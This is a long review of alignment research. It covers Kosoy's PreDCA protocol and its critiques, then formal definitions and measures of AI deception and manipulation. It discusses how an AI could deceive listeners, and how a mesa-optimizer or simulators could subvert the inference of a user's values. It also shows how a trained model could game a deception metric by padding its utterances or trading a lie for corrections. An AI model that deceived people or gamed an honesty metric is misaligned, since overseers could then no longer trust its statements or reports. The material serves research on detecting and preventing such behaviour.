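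Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* instead describes the world from outside, with the agent as part of it. Each hypothesis covers both physical states and the results of computations. A function called the *bridge transform* determines which computations the physical universe carries out.

Roughly, a program is running if the physical world would have been different had the program's output been different. If a robot turns left when a program outputs 0 and right when it outputs 1, the robot's path depends on the output, so the program is running. If nobody ever multiplies 7 by 9, whether on paper, in their head or by laying out tiles in 7 rows of 9, nothing in the world depends on the answer, so that computation isn't running. A brain's response to what it sees and hears is also a computation, so the same test is supposed to detect people.

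The test doesn't work if the agent's beliefs form a single probability distribution, because under the bridge transform nearly every program then counts as always running. Kosoy and Appel therefore use *infra-Bayesian* beliefs, which consist of a set of distributions. The agent gives no distribution more weight than another, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case expected result across the set.

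*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* (Soto, 2022) gives a counterexample with two programs. One tries to show that a set of axioms is consistent by searching for a mathematical structure that satisfies them, and the other searches for a contradiction. If either succeeds, the other can't. Suppose a computer runs only the first program and turns on a lamp if it succeeds. An AI that understands logic knows that the two outputs are linked. When it imagines a different output for the second program, it must also imagine a different output for the first, which would change whether the lamp is on. So the second program passes the test even though no computer is running it.

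Soto concluded that the test actually finds the programs whose outputs the universe contains information about, which is how Kosoy had already described it. He thought a small change could not remove this quirk because it was too natural a part of the framework.

In a later discussion he gave a more troubling version, in which the second program simulates a room where a person gets an electric shock if a computer finds a contradiction, and outputs whether the person screamed. With a suitable time limit, this output is always the opposite of the first program's. The question is then whether a harmless search for a mathematical structure counts as running a simulation of someone in pain.

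Kosoy replied that it doesn't. A simulated person produces many outputs besides the scream, and the universe contains information about those only if something computes them. The harmless search determines only one yes-or-no answer, so the bridge transform finds no person in it. Soto accepted this. Kosoy also accepts that any program she knows to be functionally equivalent to an uploaded human counts as an uploaded human. The two programs are therefore a counterexample to the ordinary meaning of "running", but they don't show that the test would detect people who aren't there.

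### Computations the AI could not dislike

The original bridge transform had a more serious problem, which Kosoy and Appel called the *monotonicity principle*. Whenever the transform allowed for some possibility, it also allowed for the same possibility with more programs running. Under every hypothesis, it was therefore possible that all programs were running. An infra-Bayesian agent prepares for the worst case. If it disliked a computation, the worst case would include that computation whatever the agent did, so the agent would have no reason to prevent it.

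Suppose that running a simulation of someone in pain subtracts 10 points, and the agent can choose whether to start it. The last column of the table uses a later definition, the conservative bridge transform.

| Choice | Worst-case loss, original transform | Worst-case loss, conservative transform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start the simulation | 10 | 10 |
| Don't start it | 10 | 0 |

With the original transform, the agent is indifferent. The theory therefore had to exclude any goal that treats a computation as bad, such as the wish that nobody suffer. A PreDCA user with that wish would have a utility function that the AI couldn't represent. In a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* about a year later, Kosoy called the apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. Every solution she knew of required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

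Marcus Ogren presented a new version in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), with mathematics by Kosoy. Its conservative transform starts with everything the original transform allows. It then keeps only the possibilities in which the physical world leaves as many outputs as possible undetermined, and adds back whatever is needed for a consistent hypothesis. A program now counts as running only when the agent's beliefs tie its output to something physical. Ogren proves that the result is always a valid hypothesis and that applying the transform a second time changes nothing. Unlike the original transform, the conservative transform can yield hypotheses in which certain programs aren't running.

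Soto had expected that only a theoretical breakthrough could remove this restriction. He seems to have been too pessimistic, since the new definition uses the old transform as its first step, but the repair creates another problem. Suppose a program has two possible outputs, 1 and 2, and the universe has only one possible physical history. If the agent has no idea how outputs relate to physics, the conservative transform implies that the program isn't running. If the agent then narrows its beliefs to "the output is 1", the transform implies that the program is running. Narrowing the belief has added a possibility that the broader belief excluded, which can't happen with the original transform. This is awkward in a definition meant to detect people because, as Ogren points out, complete ignorance about how computations relate to physics becomes confidence that they are unrelated.

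Soto also objected that the theory doesn't define how many times a computation runs. Kosoy argues on philosophical grounds that the number doesn't matter, but many users would say that two people in identical pain is worse than one. The objection remains open in the 2025 version, where the agent's losses still depend on which computations run, and two exact copies of the same run still count as one.

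### Measuring agency in bits

Once the AI knows which programs are running, it has to decide which ones are agents and what they want. PreDCA measures how well a program $G$ pursues a utility function $U$ by comparing it with random policies:

$$g(G\mid U)=-\log_2 P_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[U(\pi)\ge U(G)\big].$$

Here $\xi$ is a probability distribution over policies. If a policy drawn from $\xi$ has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing at least as well as the program, $g$ is 10 bits. Each additional bit halves that chance.

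By itself, a high $g$ is too easy to achieve, because anything scores highly for some $U$. A table, for example, scores highly if $U$ rewards being exactly that table. PreDCA therefore subtracts the complexity $K(U)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $U$. The probability that $U$ is $G$'s utility function is proportional to $2^{g-K(U)}$, and $G$'s overall agency is the maximum of $g-K(U)$ over all $U$.

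A commenter on the proposal noticed that a contrived utility function could still win. Suppose a clerk decides whether to approve each of 100 loan applications. She wants to approve exactly the loans that people will repay, and she gets 88 decisions right. If random policies toss a fair coin for each decision, about one in $2^{50}$ does at least as well, so $g$ is 50. But a utility function that rewards only making all 100 of her actual decisions, mistakes included, gives a $g$ of 100, because only one random policy in $2^{100}$ matches them all.

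| Utility function | $g$ | $K(U)$ | $g-K(U)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve the loans that people will repay | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Act exactly as this clerk's brain does | 100 | 40 | 60 |

The contrived function has a 20-bit advantage, which makes it about a million times more probable. An AI that adopted it would treat the clerk's 12 mistakes as things she wanted.

The contrived function gets 100 bits however badly she does, because she always acts exactly like herself. The truer function scores higher only if she makes at most 5 mistakes. A real brain takes vastly more than 40 bits to describe, but a person also makes many choices. With random policies of this kind, the contrived function can outscore the truer one once the choices outnumber the bits needed to describe the brain. The commenter wasn't sure how plausible that was.

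The result depends on what counts as a random policy. If short programs are more likely than long ones, the clerk's own policy, which takes 40 bits to write down, has a probability of about $2^{-40}$. The contrived function then gets a $g$ of at most about 40 and a total of about 0. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses the same idea in a revised measure called ADAM, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure. If the agent's beliefs about its environment are already known, the measure for a policy $\pi$ is

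$$g_0(\pi)=\sup_U\Big(\min_{\pi':\,E[U\mid\pi']\ge E[U\mid\pi]}K(\pi')-K(U)\Big).$$

The first term is the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as $\pi$. For the contrived function, that program has to reproduce the clerk's own policy, so her score is 40 − 40 = 0. For the truer function, suppose the shortest program that gets at least 88 decisions right is 30 bits long. Her score is then 30 − 10 = 20, which is higher than her score for the contrived function.

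This answers the original counterexample, but another reader found a new one. A program can describe a general method for maximizing any function and then name the function to maximize. If the method takes 5 bits, the whole program takes 15. This program may do better than the clerk, in which case the truer function's score falls to 5. Even an excellent decision-maker would get a low score, because a program for near-perfect optimization can be short even if nobody could ever finish running it. Kosoy agreed that this was important. She regards a measure that ignores computing time as only a toy model, and expects a realistic measure to account for computing time.

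A high score also doesn't determine what the person wants. Kosoy had conjectured that if one policy is ideal for two utility functions, the two must be equivalent, apart from a local change of scale. A reader suggested a counterexample from Go, where changing the value of a strange position from −1 to −1.01 shouldn't change the best way to play. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as she had stated it, because a policy that is ideal for any such utility function is still ideal if the function is set to 0 after some action the policy never takes. She suggested repairs, but a further counterexample cast doubt on the conjecture in another setting.

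This matters for an AI that will have options its user never had. If the clerk has never approved a loan without references, her decisions show that she disapproves of doing so but not how strongly. The AI may need to know the strength of her disapproval to decide whether an exception is worth making.

### Precursors and inconsistent counterfactuals

An agent $H$ is a precursor of the AI if $H$ could have followed some policy that would have kept the AI's code from running. Suppose an engineer called Ada started the AI at noon. If she had gone home at 11, the code wouldn't have run, so she is a precursor. An agent that the AI builds later is not a precursor, which prevents the AI from creating someone who is easy to please and serving that agent instead. The AI also gains nothing by changing Ada's preferences, since the protocol uses only the preferences she had before the AI started.

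Kosoy noticed that the definition might miss Ada. If the hypothesis already implies that she starts the AI, then "Ada goes home at 11" contradicts it, and the calculation returns an empty result instead of a world without the AI. When a reader asked why the AI's creator wouldn't obviously fit the definition, Kosoy explained that the theory's usual counterfactuals, which she calls hard, make sense only for things that the hypothesis leaves open. An agent can reasonably leave its own future actions open, but it may know exactly what someone else did in the past.

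Kosoy proposed *soft counterfactuals* as a fix. The AI would also consider weaker versions of the hypothesis that aren't much more complicated. One might keep the laws of physics and the layout of the laboratory but leave open what Ada did that morning. The AI would apply the counterfactual to these versions and rescale the result. She also thought the problem might not matter, because hypotheses that fix Ada's choice may be too complicated to get much weight.

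Neither reply includes a proof. Kosoy conceded the counterexample and said one of her main concerns was that the definition of a precursor might have major conceptual holes. She later sketched another definition of causal influence between programs, which applies the bridge transform twice, but wasn't sure which of two versions was correct.

A commenter raised a different worry, that someone could destroy or fake the evidence of what the user did. Soto answered that the AI would reconstruct the whole past from the traces that events leave behind, rather than rely on a few records. The commenter asked whether anyone could show that enough traces would survive. Soto thought an AI that couldn't reconstruct the past would probably also be too weak to be dangerous, which is a guess about capabilities and not a property of the definition.

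### Choosing the user

Many others are precursors too, including Ada's parents and perhaps some prehistoric ancestors. Kosoy therefore added a way to pick out the user as the precursor in the tightest causal loop with the AI. The AI's influence on Ada is measured by how much information her observations would carry about its actions if it acted at random for a while. Her influence on the AI is measured the same way, with the roles reversed.

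Suppose Ada reads the AI's screen and types a reply within 10 seconds, while her manager reads a log and replies within an hour. Influence passes from the AI to Ada and back sooner than it does through her manager, so Ada is the user. Kosoy noted that the two directions of influence aren't symmetrical. Ada can see every character the AI displays, but the AI's sensors can't detect every nerve signal in her brain.

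Soto asked whether a simulator could get inside this loop. If the AI believes it is in a simulation, it may also believe that the simulators see its output and respond within 1 second, before the simulated Ada can. If the nearest agent always counted as the user, the AI would serve the simulators.

Kosoy's answer was to count every agent within some threshold as a user and discard any hypothesis that doesn't contain exactly one user. With a threshold of 1 minute, this hypothesis contains both Ada and a simulator, so the AI discards it. The simulators can't leave Ada out, because the AI will reject their simulation unless it matches what the AI observes. The simulation must therefore compute her responses to the AI and the AI's responses to her. Soto suggested that the simulators might slow her down through tiny changes in parts of her brain that the AI doesn't know in detail. Kosoy replied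 that a small delay would leave her within the threshold.

Kosoy was more concerned that the simulation might contain only a rough model of Ada, good enough to produce what the AI's camera shows but too crude to count as an agent. The simulator would then be the only agent within the threshold, and the hypothesis would survive. She suggested defining a coarse-grained agent that could also count as a user, or perhaps showing that anything so similar to Ada would have to be a real agent with similar goals. In 2023, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* questioned whether such a crude model could fool the AI, but left the problem unresolved.

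By then Kosoy no longer thought the AI needed a separate classifier for malign precursors, a part of PreDCA she had never had a concrete plan for. She hoped to replace it with a theorem. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* conjectures that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar beliefs and share most of their evidence.

Suppose Bob is Alice's assistant, and some simulators would want to simulate Alice because she is influential. An agent that reasons from its own viewpoint may think this gives Alice, but not Bob, a good reason to believe in the simulation. But to simulate Alice in detail, the simulators must also simulate Bob, because she watches him all day. A physicalist Bob therefore expects to be in that simulation too, and gives it about as much credence as Alice does. If the conjecture holds for an AI and its user, any simulation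 hypothesis that convinces the AI should also convince the user, who would then want the AI to act on it.

Kosoy points out that the theorem might hold only if the two agents have similar utility functions. The argument would then be circular, because the theorem is meant to help show that the AI acquires the user's goals. The conjecture also requires the user to reason at least roughly like a physicalist agent, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledges that it is unclear whether people do.

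PreDCA doesn't give the user a veto. Once the AI is confident it has correctly identified its user, it defers to that user only as far as the inferred utility function requires. Kosoy lists this as a weakness, although she doubts that corrigibility is a clear enough concept to build a protocol around. Carey wanted an emergency button for situations where the AI is wrong about what people value. In those situations, PreDCA would be no safer than the faulty robot in his games.

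### Optimizers in the updating procedure

A *mesa-optimizer* is a learned part of an AI that pursues its own goal. Kosoy argued that PreDCA's defence against malign hypotheses would also work against mesa-optimizers. The AI learns only its hypotheses and calculates its actions from them, so a mesa-optimizer would have to be inside a hypothesis, where it would look like a malign simulation.

Soto objected that a real AI couldn't compare every hypothesis one by one. It would need shortcuts for updating its beliefs, and a mesa-optimizer could form in those shortcuts, partly or entirely outside any hypothesis. The mesa-optimizer might then favour hypotheses that model the user slightly wrongly, in ways that change what the AI does.

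Kosoy replied that the AI wouldn't use such shortcuts, because its learning algorithm would converge on the correct hypothesis with high probability. A mathematical proof, or at least a well-supported conjecture, would back this claim. Researchers already have such proofs for some simple learning methods. She also considered that a program might hack the computer it runs on. She hopes to give the AI initial beliefs under which most programs are harmless, so that it is neither too cautious about running programs nor too confident that running them is safe.

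Another reader objected that PreDCA was then solving the problem by assuming an ideal learning theory that nobody has. Soto felt the same way, though he thought Kosoy might have unpublished reasons for optimism. The objection seems fair, and it remains open. Kosoy herself says that researchers will still have to find out what guarantees deep learning provides and modify them, or invent a different algorithm.

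Soto's main worry was the broader one that PreDCA may only have moved the danger from the search over AI programs to the AI's own search over hypotheses. The space of hypotheses is enormous, perhaps as large as the space of possible AI programs. Attacks could take so many forms that he doubted any procedure designed by humans could remove them all.

Kosoy answered with an analogy to cryptography. Cryptographers can't list every way to attack a protocol, but they can prove that no attack within a given model will succeed, assuming that certain computations are as hard as they seem. Soto agreed that a large variety of attacks doesn't make a defence impossible.

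The analogy shows only that a proof might be possible, and attackers have broken protocols that had valid proofs. Cryptographers start with a fairly clear idea of what the attacker must not learn, while a proof for PreDCA would have to start from a definition of what the user values. In the loan example, the definition gave the wrong function even without an attacker, so proving that nobody can interfere with the calculation wouldn't help the clerk.

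### Physicalist Superimitation

Kosoy has since developed PreDCA into *Physicalist Superimitation*, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes as a still informal approach to a provably aligned AI. She later changed its name to Computational Superimitation, and the name of infra-Bayesian physicalism to Formal Computational Realism. A *superimitator* receives another agent's policy and pursues that agent's goals much better than the agent does. An ordinary imitator of the clerk would get about 88 of the 100 decisions right, while a superimitator would work out that the clerk wants to approve the loans people will repay, and try to get all 100 right.

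The design keeps the main parts of PreDCA. It detects agents by combining the bridge transform with ADAM and identifies the user by a tight causal loop with the AI. For example, the AI might be switched on in a room where the user can see its screen and the AI can see the user through a camera. The designers would have to make sure that no other agent is in the room. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* compares the risk of another agent being present to the film *The Fly*. Because the AI would imitate only the user's past, it would still have no reason to change the user.

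Superimitation itself has a difficulty. The AI can infer someone's goals almost perfectly only if that person already pursues them almost perfectly, but then it has nothing to improve. If the person is less capable, the AI's errors in inferring the goals may cancel out the benefit of pursuing those goals better. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests giving the imitator an advantage that doesn't depend on the user's mistakes, such as more possible actions, better sensors or a faster computer. It favors the faster computer, because an AI whose only advantages were better sensors and more possible actions might be unable to compete with other designs.

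A common objection is that people don't have utility functions. Kosoy replies that anyone who asks whether an AI is good for people already assumes that people have values, at least approximately. She compares these values to the sun's centre of mass, which isn't perfectly well defined but is precise enough for much of astronomy. If the simple version of the theory fails because people consist of several agents or have preferences that change over time, she would extend it. Her reply justifies starting with utility functions, but it doesn't show that the function ADAM picks out is the one a person would endorse. Soto feared that the inferred values would include quirks of our civilization that no formula can separate from what people really care about.

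*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also says that a proof of alignment should show that the AI approximately maximizes the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. The AI may still learn things the user doesn't know, as long as it starts from beliefs compatible with the user's. Nobody has proved this for Physicalist Superimitation, and some of what a proof would need doesn't exist yet. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the biggest gap in the underlying theory is now that it has no account of learning. There is no proof that a physicalist agent's results approach those of the best policy as it gains experience.

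Kosoy's funding proposal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, describes a two-person team working on this, Kosoy and Appel, which spent about $400,000 in a year. Kosoy sought money to hire a third researcher but raised none on the platform where she posted the proposal. She presents Physicalist Superimitation as one candidate among possible protocols and lists more basic questions as the team's main focus. The recent work she lists, including a 2025 paper on infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory, also concerns those questions.

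No one appears to have built a toy environment in which an AI carries out the whole procedure, from detecting programs to adopting a user's values. Researchers have worked out small examples for the bridge transform, such as the program with two outputs, and have applied the theory to simple cases in quantum mechanics. The agency measure is harder to test because no algorithm can compute $K(U)$ for every $U$. A natural starting point would be policies that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can carry out. For these, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives an upper limit on the agency score but leaves open how close any policy comes to it.

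Kosoy intends to test the theory in practice. She hopes to eventually build a superintelligent AI based on this design or a later version of it, after studying scaled-down models with interpretability tools derived from the same theory. She supports a global moratorium on advanced AI that would also apply to her own group. Without one, she doesn't promise to wait for academic consensus, because she expects other projects to build an unaligned superintelligence first.

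## Formal definitions of deception and manipulation

An AI that had correctly inferred its user's values might still lie whenever a lie served those values. Ruling out deception therefore requires a separate definition of it. Philosophers commonly define deceiving someone as intentionally causing them to hold a false belief that the deceiver doesn't share. This definition is hard to apply to machines because researchers disagree about whether machines have beliefs or intentions.

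Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition from earlier work by Ward and others that infers both from an agent's behaviour. A speaker $S$ deceives a target $T$ about a proposition $\varphi$ if three conditions hold:

1. $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision.
2. $T$ believes $\varphi$, and $\varphi$ is false.
3. $S$ does not believe $\varphi$.

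### Belief and intention in a causal game

The definition applies to a *structural causal game*, which resembles the causal influence diagrams that Everitt and colleagues used for reward tampering but can contain several agents. The game also gives the probabilities for every variable that isn't a decision. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent observes before deciding. Each agent chooses a policy that maximizes its expected total utility.

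All the randomness comes at the start, in a draw called the *setting*. Once the setting and the policies are fixed, every variable has exactly one value. A researcher can therefore work out what an agent would have done if it had observed something else, and the definitions of belief and intention rely on this.

An agent *believes* a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it is false. A commuter who takes an umbrella believes that it will rain if she would have left the umbrella at home after seeing a clear forecast. If she carries one every day whatever the forecast, her behaviour doesn't reveal what she expects, and under this definition she doesn't believe that it will rain.

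An agent *intentionally causes* an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing its policy over some alternative. The test is whether the agent would be willing to switch to the alternative if the outcome were guaranteed. Someone who drives to a shop for milk would be willing to stay at home if the milk were guaranteed to arrive anyway, so she intends to get milk. She doesn't intend to add to the traffic, because guaranteeing the traffic would give her no reason to stay at home.

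### The war game

In the main example, $S$ is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its own type and either defends or retreats. $T$ sees this choice but not the type, and decides whether to attack. $T$ gets 1 for attacking a weak $S$ or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. $S$ gets 2 if $T$ doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. $T$'s policy is to attack if $S$ retreats and hold back if $S$ defends.

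| Policy of $S$ | Utility when strong | Utility when weak | Average for $S$ | Average for $T$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Be honest: defend if strong, retreat if weak | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 1 |

$S$ does best by always defending. Neither side can then gain by changing its own policy, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose $S$ is weak and defends. $T$ holds back, as it would if it had observed that $S$ was strong, and it would have attacked if it had observed that $S$ was weak. $T$ therefore falsely believes that $S$ is strong. If $T$ were certain to hold back, $S$ would earn 3 in every case by being honest, which is better than 2.9, so preventing the attack is $S$'s reason for not being honest. $S$ also defends whatever its type, so it doesn't count as believing that it is strong. (The paper says "weak" here, but the third condition requires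 "strong".) All three conditions hold, so $S$ deceives $T$.

### Deceived or merely uninformed

A signal that $S$ always sends carries no information. By Bayes' rule, $T$'s probability that $S$ is strong after seeing it defend is

$$\frac{0.9\times 1}{0.9\times 1+0.1\times 1}=0.9,$$

the same as before. If $T$ had seen nothing, it would also have held back. $T$ isn't even overconfident, since $S$ really is strong nine times out of ten. It counts as believing that $S$ is strong only because the definition looks at what $T$ does and has no place for degrees of belief.

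The forum essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* raises the same puzzle about a predator that copies its prey's mating signal. Once the prey have adapted, the signal no longer favours either "mate" or "predator", and the essay asks whether it still deceives them. According to the essay, some writers accept that it doesn't so that they can keep a tidy formal definition. They include the philosophers Don Fallis and Peter J. Lewis, although both agree that the signal seems deceptive.

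*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) defines lying by the accepted meanings of messages, without requiring a model of how anyone will respond. A message is deceptive if, according to the sender's model of the receiver, it leads to beliefs farther from the truth than another message she could have sent. This definition compares a message with the available alternatives instead of with the receiver's prior beliefs.

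In the war game, attacking after a retreat makes sense only if $T$ then thinks that $S$ is at least as likely to be weak as strong. A weak $S$ could therefore lower $T$'s probability that it is strong from 0.9 to 0.5 or less by retreating, so by Sobel's test it deceives $T$ by defending. $T$ starts out uninformed and $S$ keeps it that way, which seems a better explanation of what is wrong with the signal. But Sobel's test is demanding, because a speaker can nearly always say something more informative.

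The causal definition gives the same result but has a gap. It requires $S$ to cause $T$'s decision, but not to cause the false belief. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (Heidenreich, 2016) collects conditions that most philosophers accept and checks formal definitions against them. One condition is that a deceiver must supply evidence for the false conclusion. In Heidenreich's example, a friend tells a customer that an estate agent is an expert. If the customer believes this only because of the friend, the agent hasn't deceived anyone, even if he dresses to look like an expert.

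Suppose an agent truthfully describes a flat's garden to persuade a customer to visit. She comes, but she would have stayed at home if a friend hadn't wrongly told her that there was also a garage. The agent knows nothing about a garage. He intentionally caused her visit, she acted on a false belief, and he doesn't share that belief. All three conditions hold, so the definition wrongly classifies an honest agent as a deceiver.

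One repair is to require that $T$ would not have held the false belief if $S$ had followed the alternative policy. If the agent had said nothing, the customer would still have expected a garage, so the repair clears him. A weak $S$ in the war game remains a deceiver, because honesty would have revealed its weakness. (Definitions of causation have needed repairs of this sort too.)

The verdict then depends even more on which alternative the researcher chooses. Sahbane and colleagues use honesty as the alternative to always defending. Suppose they had used always retreating instead. If $T$ were certain to hold back, always retreating would earn $S$ only 2.1 on average, so $S$ would still prefer to defend. By the test of intention, preventing the attack then doesn't count as $S$'s reason for defending, so the first condition fails, although $S$ behaves as before.

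### The sincerely mistaken speaker

The third condition has trouble with honest mistakes. Suppose two estate agents sincerely but wrongly think a flat has new wiring. The first would have told the customer if he had learned the truth, so he counts as believing what he says and isn't a deceiver.

The second would have praised the wiring whatever he had learned. Like the commuter who carries an umbrella every day, he doesn't respond to the facts, so he counts as not believing what he said and therefore as deceiving the customer. That verdict is reasonable for deciding whether to rely on him, but wrong about whether he knew his statement was false.

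A second decision could separate the two questions. If the agent would pay the price of a rewired flat for himself, he presumably believes what he says. The war game has no such decision, so it can't test this repair. (The human simulator raises the same difficulty, because its answers follow what people would believe and not what the predictor has worked out.)

*AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), defines deception without requiring intention. The definition requires that the listener's belief differ from the speaker's, that the listener respond rationally to that belief, and that the speaker actually or potentially benefit. The listener's belief need not be false. If an agent says a flat has new wiring while believing it doesn't, and the wiring turns out to be new, this can count as deception under this definition but not under the causal one.

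One definition distinguishes deception from an AI's ordinary fabrications by requiring that false signals become more likely as they become more useful, recur in similar contexts, and measurably change what the listener does. An invented citation that happens to impress one user isn't deception by this standard. But a single decisive lie told in a situation that never recurred might not count either, because nobody could show that it was reproducible.

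### Two ways to prevent deception in training

Sahbane and colleagues tested two ways of keeping $S$ honest. The first, *path-specific objectives*, removes the arrow from $S$'s decision to $T$'s decision during training. In the war game, $S$ can then gain only by doing what suits its type, so it learns the honest policy.

But this also removes any reason for $S$ to influence $T$ honestly. In a second game, $S$ sees a number that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and sends a number to $T$, which bets on what $S$ saw. $S$ benefits when $T$ is right, but in 10% of rounds it would benefit more if $T$ bet on the next number up, with 0 following 2. A deceptive $S$ misreports in those rounds, and $T$ still does best by trusting it, because $S$ tells the truth 90% of the time. Once the arrow is removed, nothing $S$ sends affects its utility, so $S$ doesn't learn what to send and $T$ has to guess.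 The method would likewise stop an AI from learning to teach, persuade or coordinate with people.

The second method, *shielding*, starts with a reference policy known to be safe. When training finds a better policy, the shield checks the conditions for deception in every setting and adopts the new policy only if it never deceives. In both games, $S$ learned the best honest policy. Sahbane and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. The games last one step, $T$'s policy is fixed, and the best policies are easy to work out by hand. Checking every setting might be impossible in a realistic problem.

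Their check detects every deception about the given proposition that fits the definition, but it can miss deception about other propositions. Suppose that in the second game the proposition is "the number is 0". A policy that sometimes reports 0 as 1 and 1 as 2, but always reports 2 correctly, never makes $T$ falsely believe that the number is 0. It therefore passes the check, even though it deceives $T$ about the other two numbers.

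### Measuring what the listener ends up believing

Conversations between language models have too many settings to check one by one. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead scores each conversation by what the speaker says or by how the listener's beliefs change. One model plays a house seller, a nutritionist, a charity worker or a negotiator, and another plays a trusting listener. Other model calls judge the speaker's statements and estimate the listener's beliefs.

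Their own measure is *belief misalignment*:

$$R=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert\varphi-b_n\rVert_1-\lVert\varphi-b_0\rVert_1\Big).$$

Here $\varphi$ is a list of facts, each coded as 1 if true and 0 if false. The listener's beliefs are $b_0$ before the conversation and $b_n$ after it, and $n$ is the number of utterances the speaker made. If the beliefs are also coded as 0 or 1, each distance is the number of facts the listener gets wrong, so $R$ is the average number of errors added per utterance.

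Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 conversations were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table compares this measure with four others by their correlation with these ratings, and gives the weakness that the paper's appendix lists for each.

| Measure | What it scores | Correlation | Listed weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief misalignment | Growth in the listener's errors | 0.788 | Too high if the listener misreads or overreacts, too low if the listener is sceptical |
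| Deceptive regret | Total change in the listener's beliefs | 0.738 | High when an honest speaker corrects a badly informed listener |
| Deception count | Share of utterances judged deceptive | 0.672 | Misses omissions |
| Falsehood count | Share of utterances judged false | 0.609 | Misses plausible but misleading framing |
| Deception rating | Average rating of utterances from 1 to 5 | 0.584 | Too lenient on hedged language |

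In one example, a buyer starts with two false beliefs about a house, and a truthful seller corrects both. Belief misalignment is −0.67, which fits an honest seller. Deceptive regret is 2, near the top of its usual range of 0 to 2.5, because it counts every change of belief, including corrections.

The human ratings support measuring the listener's beliefs, but they don't clearly favor either of the two measures that do so. If the 60 conversations were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.788 would run from about 0.67 to 0.87, which includes 0.738. The comparison also leaves out an important kind of deception, which exploits links between facts. For example, a seller might truthfully say that a house has many bathrooms so that the buyer wrongly infers that it has many bedrooms. Abdulhai and colleagues excluded such links because human raters would find them hard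 to evaluate reliably.

Two of the appendix's worked examples raise doubts about the estimated beliefs. In the first, a charity worker avoids mentioning that the charity has no dedicated team and hasn't yet helped 100 children. No statement is false, so the deception count is 0, while belief misalignment is 0.25, as expected for a misleading conversation. But according to the beliefs printed with the example, the donor was wrong about both facts before the conversation, so the omissions don't explain the score. It rises because the donor comes to believe that the charity has high overheads and stops believing in its planned community kitchen, even though the worker keeps describing it.

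In the second example, a nutritionist's hedged remark about carbohydrates is supposed to mislead a patient, but the patient's estimated belief about carbohydrates becomes false three remarks earlier, after the nutritionist talks about protein. Abdulhai and colleagues say that their rational listener avoids the problem of misreading, but these examples suggest that it doesn't always.

They also used belief misalignment to train a small Llama model to be less deceptive on the house-selling task. Its belief misalignment score was 0.11, 77.6% lower than the standard instruction-tuned version's 0.49. Its task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53.

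Training and testing used the same measure, so the result doesn't show whether the model became more honest or learned to exploit the formula. A seller can exploit it in at least two ways. A seller who creates two false beliefs in two utterances scores 1, but adding eight harmless remarks reduces the score to 0.2. A seller can also lie about the garage the buyer wants while correcting false beliefs about the basement and the backyard, which leaves the buyer with one fewer false belief overall and makes the score negative. Human ratings of the trained model's conversations would help show whether it uses either method.

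### Hard cases

The definitions differ most on cases between honest speech and an ordinary successful lie. In the table, a lie in Sobel's sense is roughly a message whose accepted meaning the sender believes is false. "Yes" means the case counts as lying or deception, or that belief misalignment is positive.

| Case | Causal definition | Sobel: lying | Sobel: deception | Belief misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
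| Constant signal: a weak $S$ defends | yes | no, unless defending has an accepted meaning | yes | no |
| True but misleading: an agent praises the shine of a cheap floor, and the customer infers quality | yes | no | yes | only if quality is one of the listed facts |
| Omission: an agent doesn't mention noisy neighbours to a customer who already expects quiet | yes | no | yes, if silence counts as a message | no |
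| Bluff: a poker player raises on a weak hand and the opponent folds | yes | no, unless raising has an accepted meaning | yes | yes |
| Open lie: an agent calls a flat quiet while a train shakes the windows | no | yes | no | no |
| Failed lie: an agent praises a cheap floor to someone who turns out to be a carpenter | no | yes | yes | no |
| Honest error: an agent is wrong about the wiring but would have admitted the truth | no | no | depends on whether "truth" means the facts or what the sender knows | yes |
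| Simplified teaching: a teacher tells beginners that planets move in circles | yes | yes | only if they could have followed something more accurate | no |

The failed lie matters most for safety. The causal definition and belief misalignment both require the listener to be misled, so an AI that keeps trying to deceive alert users would not count as deceptive until it misled a less alert one. Sobel's definition counts the attempt as deception, because it depends on how the sender expects the listener to respond.

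The causal definition classifies both the teacher and a swindler as deceptive, even though the teacher's pupils end up with more accurate beliefs. It also classifies bluffing in poker as deception, even though the players consent to it. Someone could accept this classification and decide separately which deceptions to allow.

Sobel's definition of deception matches ordinary judgment most closely across these cases. But applying it to an AI requires knowing how the AI expects its listener to respond, and extracting that from a neural network is a version of the ELK problem.

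### Manipulation without a manipulator

A company can manipulate its customers without deceiving them, for example by making a subscription so tedious to cancel that they give up. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) tests several criteria for manipulation against cases like this.

One popular criterion defines manipulation as hidden influence. Klenk's counterexample is an estate agent who bakes cookies before a viewing so that the house smells homely. This is still manipulation even if the buyers know what the agent is doing. Another criterion defines manipulation as influence that bypasses rational deliberation. It misses some peer pressure and wrongly includes cases where people simply accept what a credible witness tells them. Combining several criteria with "or" catches more manipulation but risks keeping the false positives of each one.

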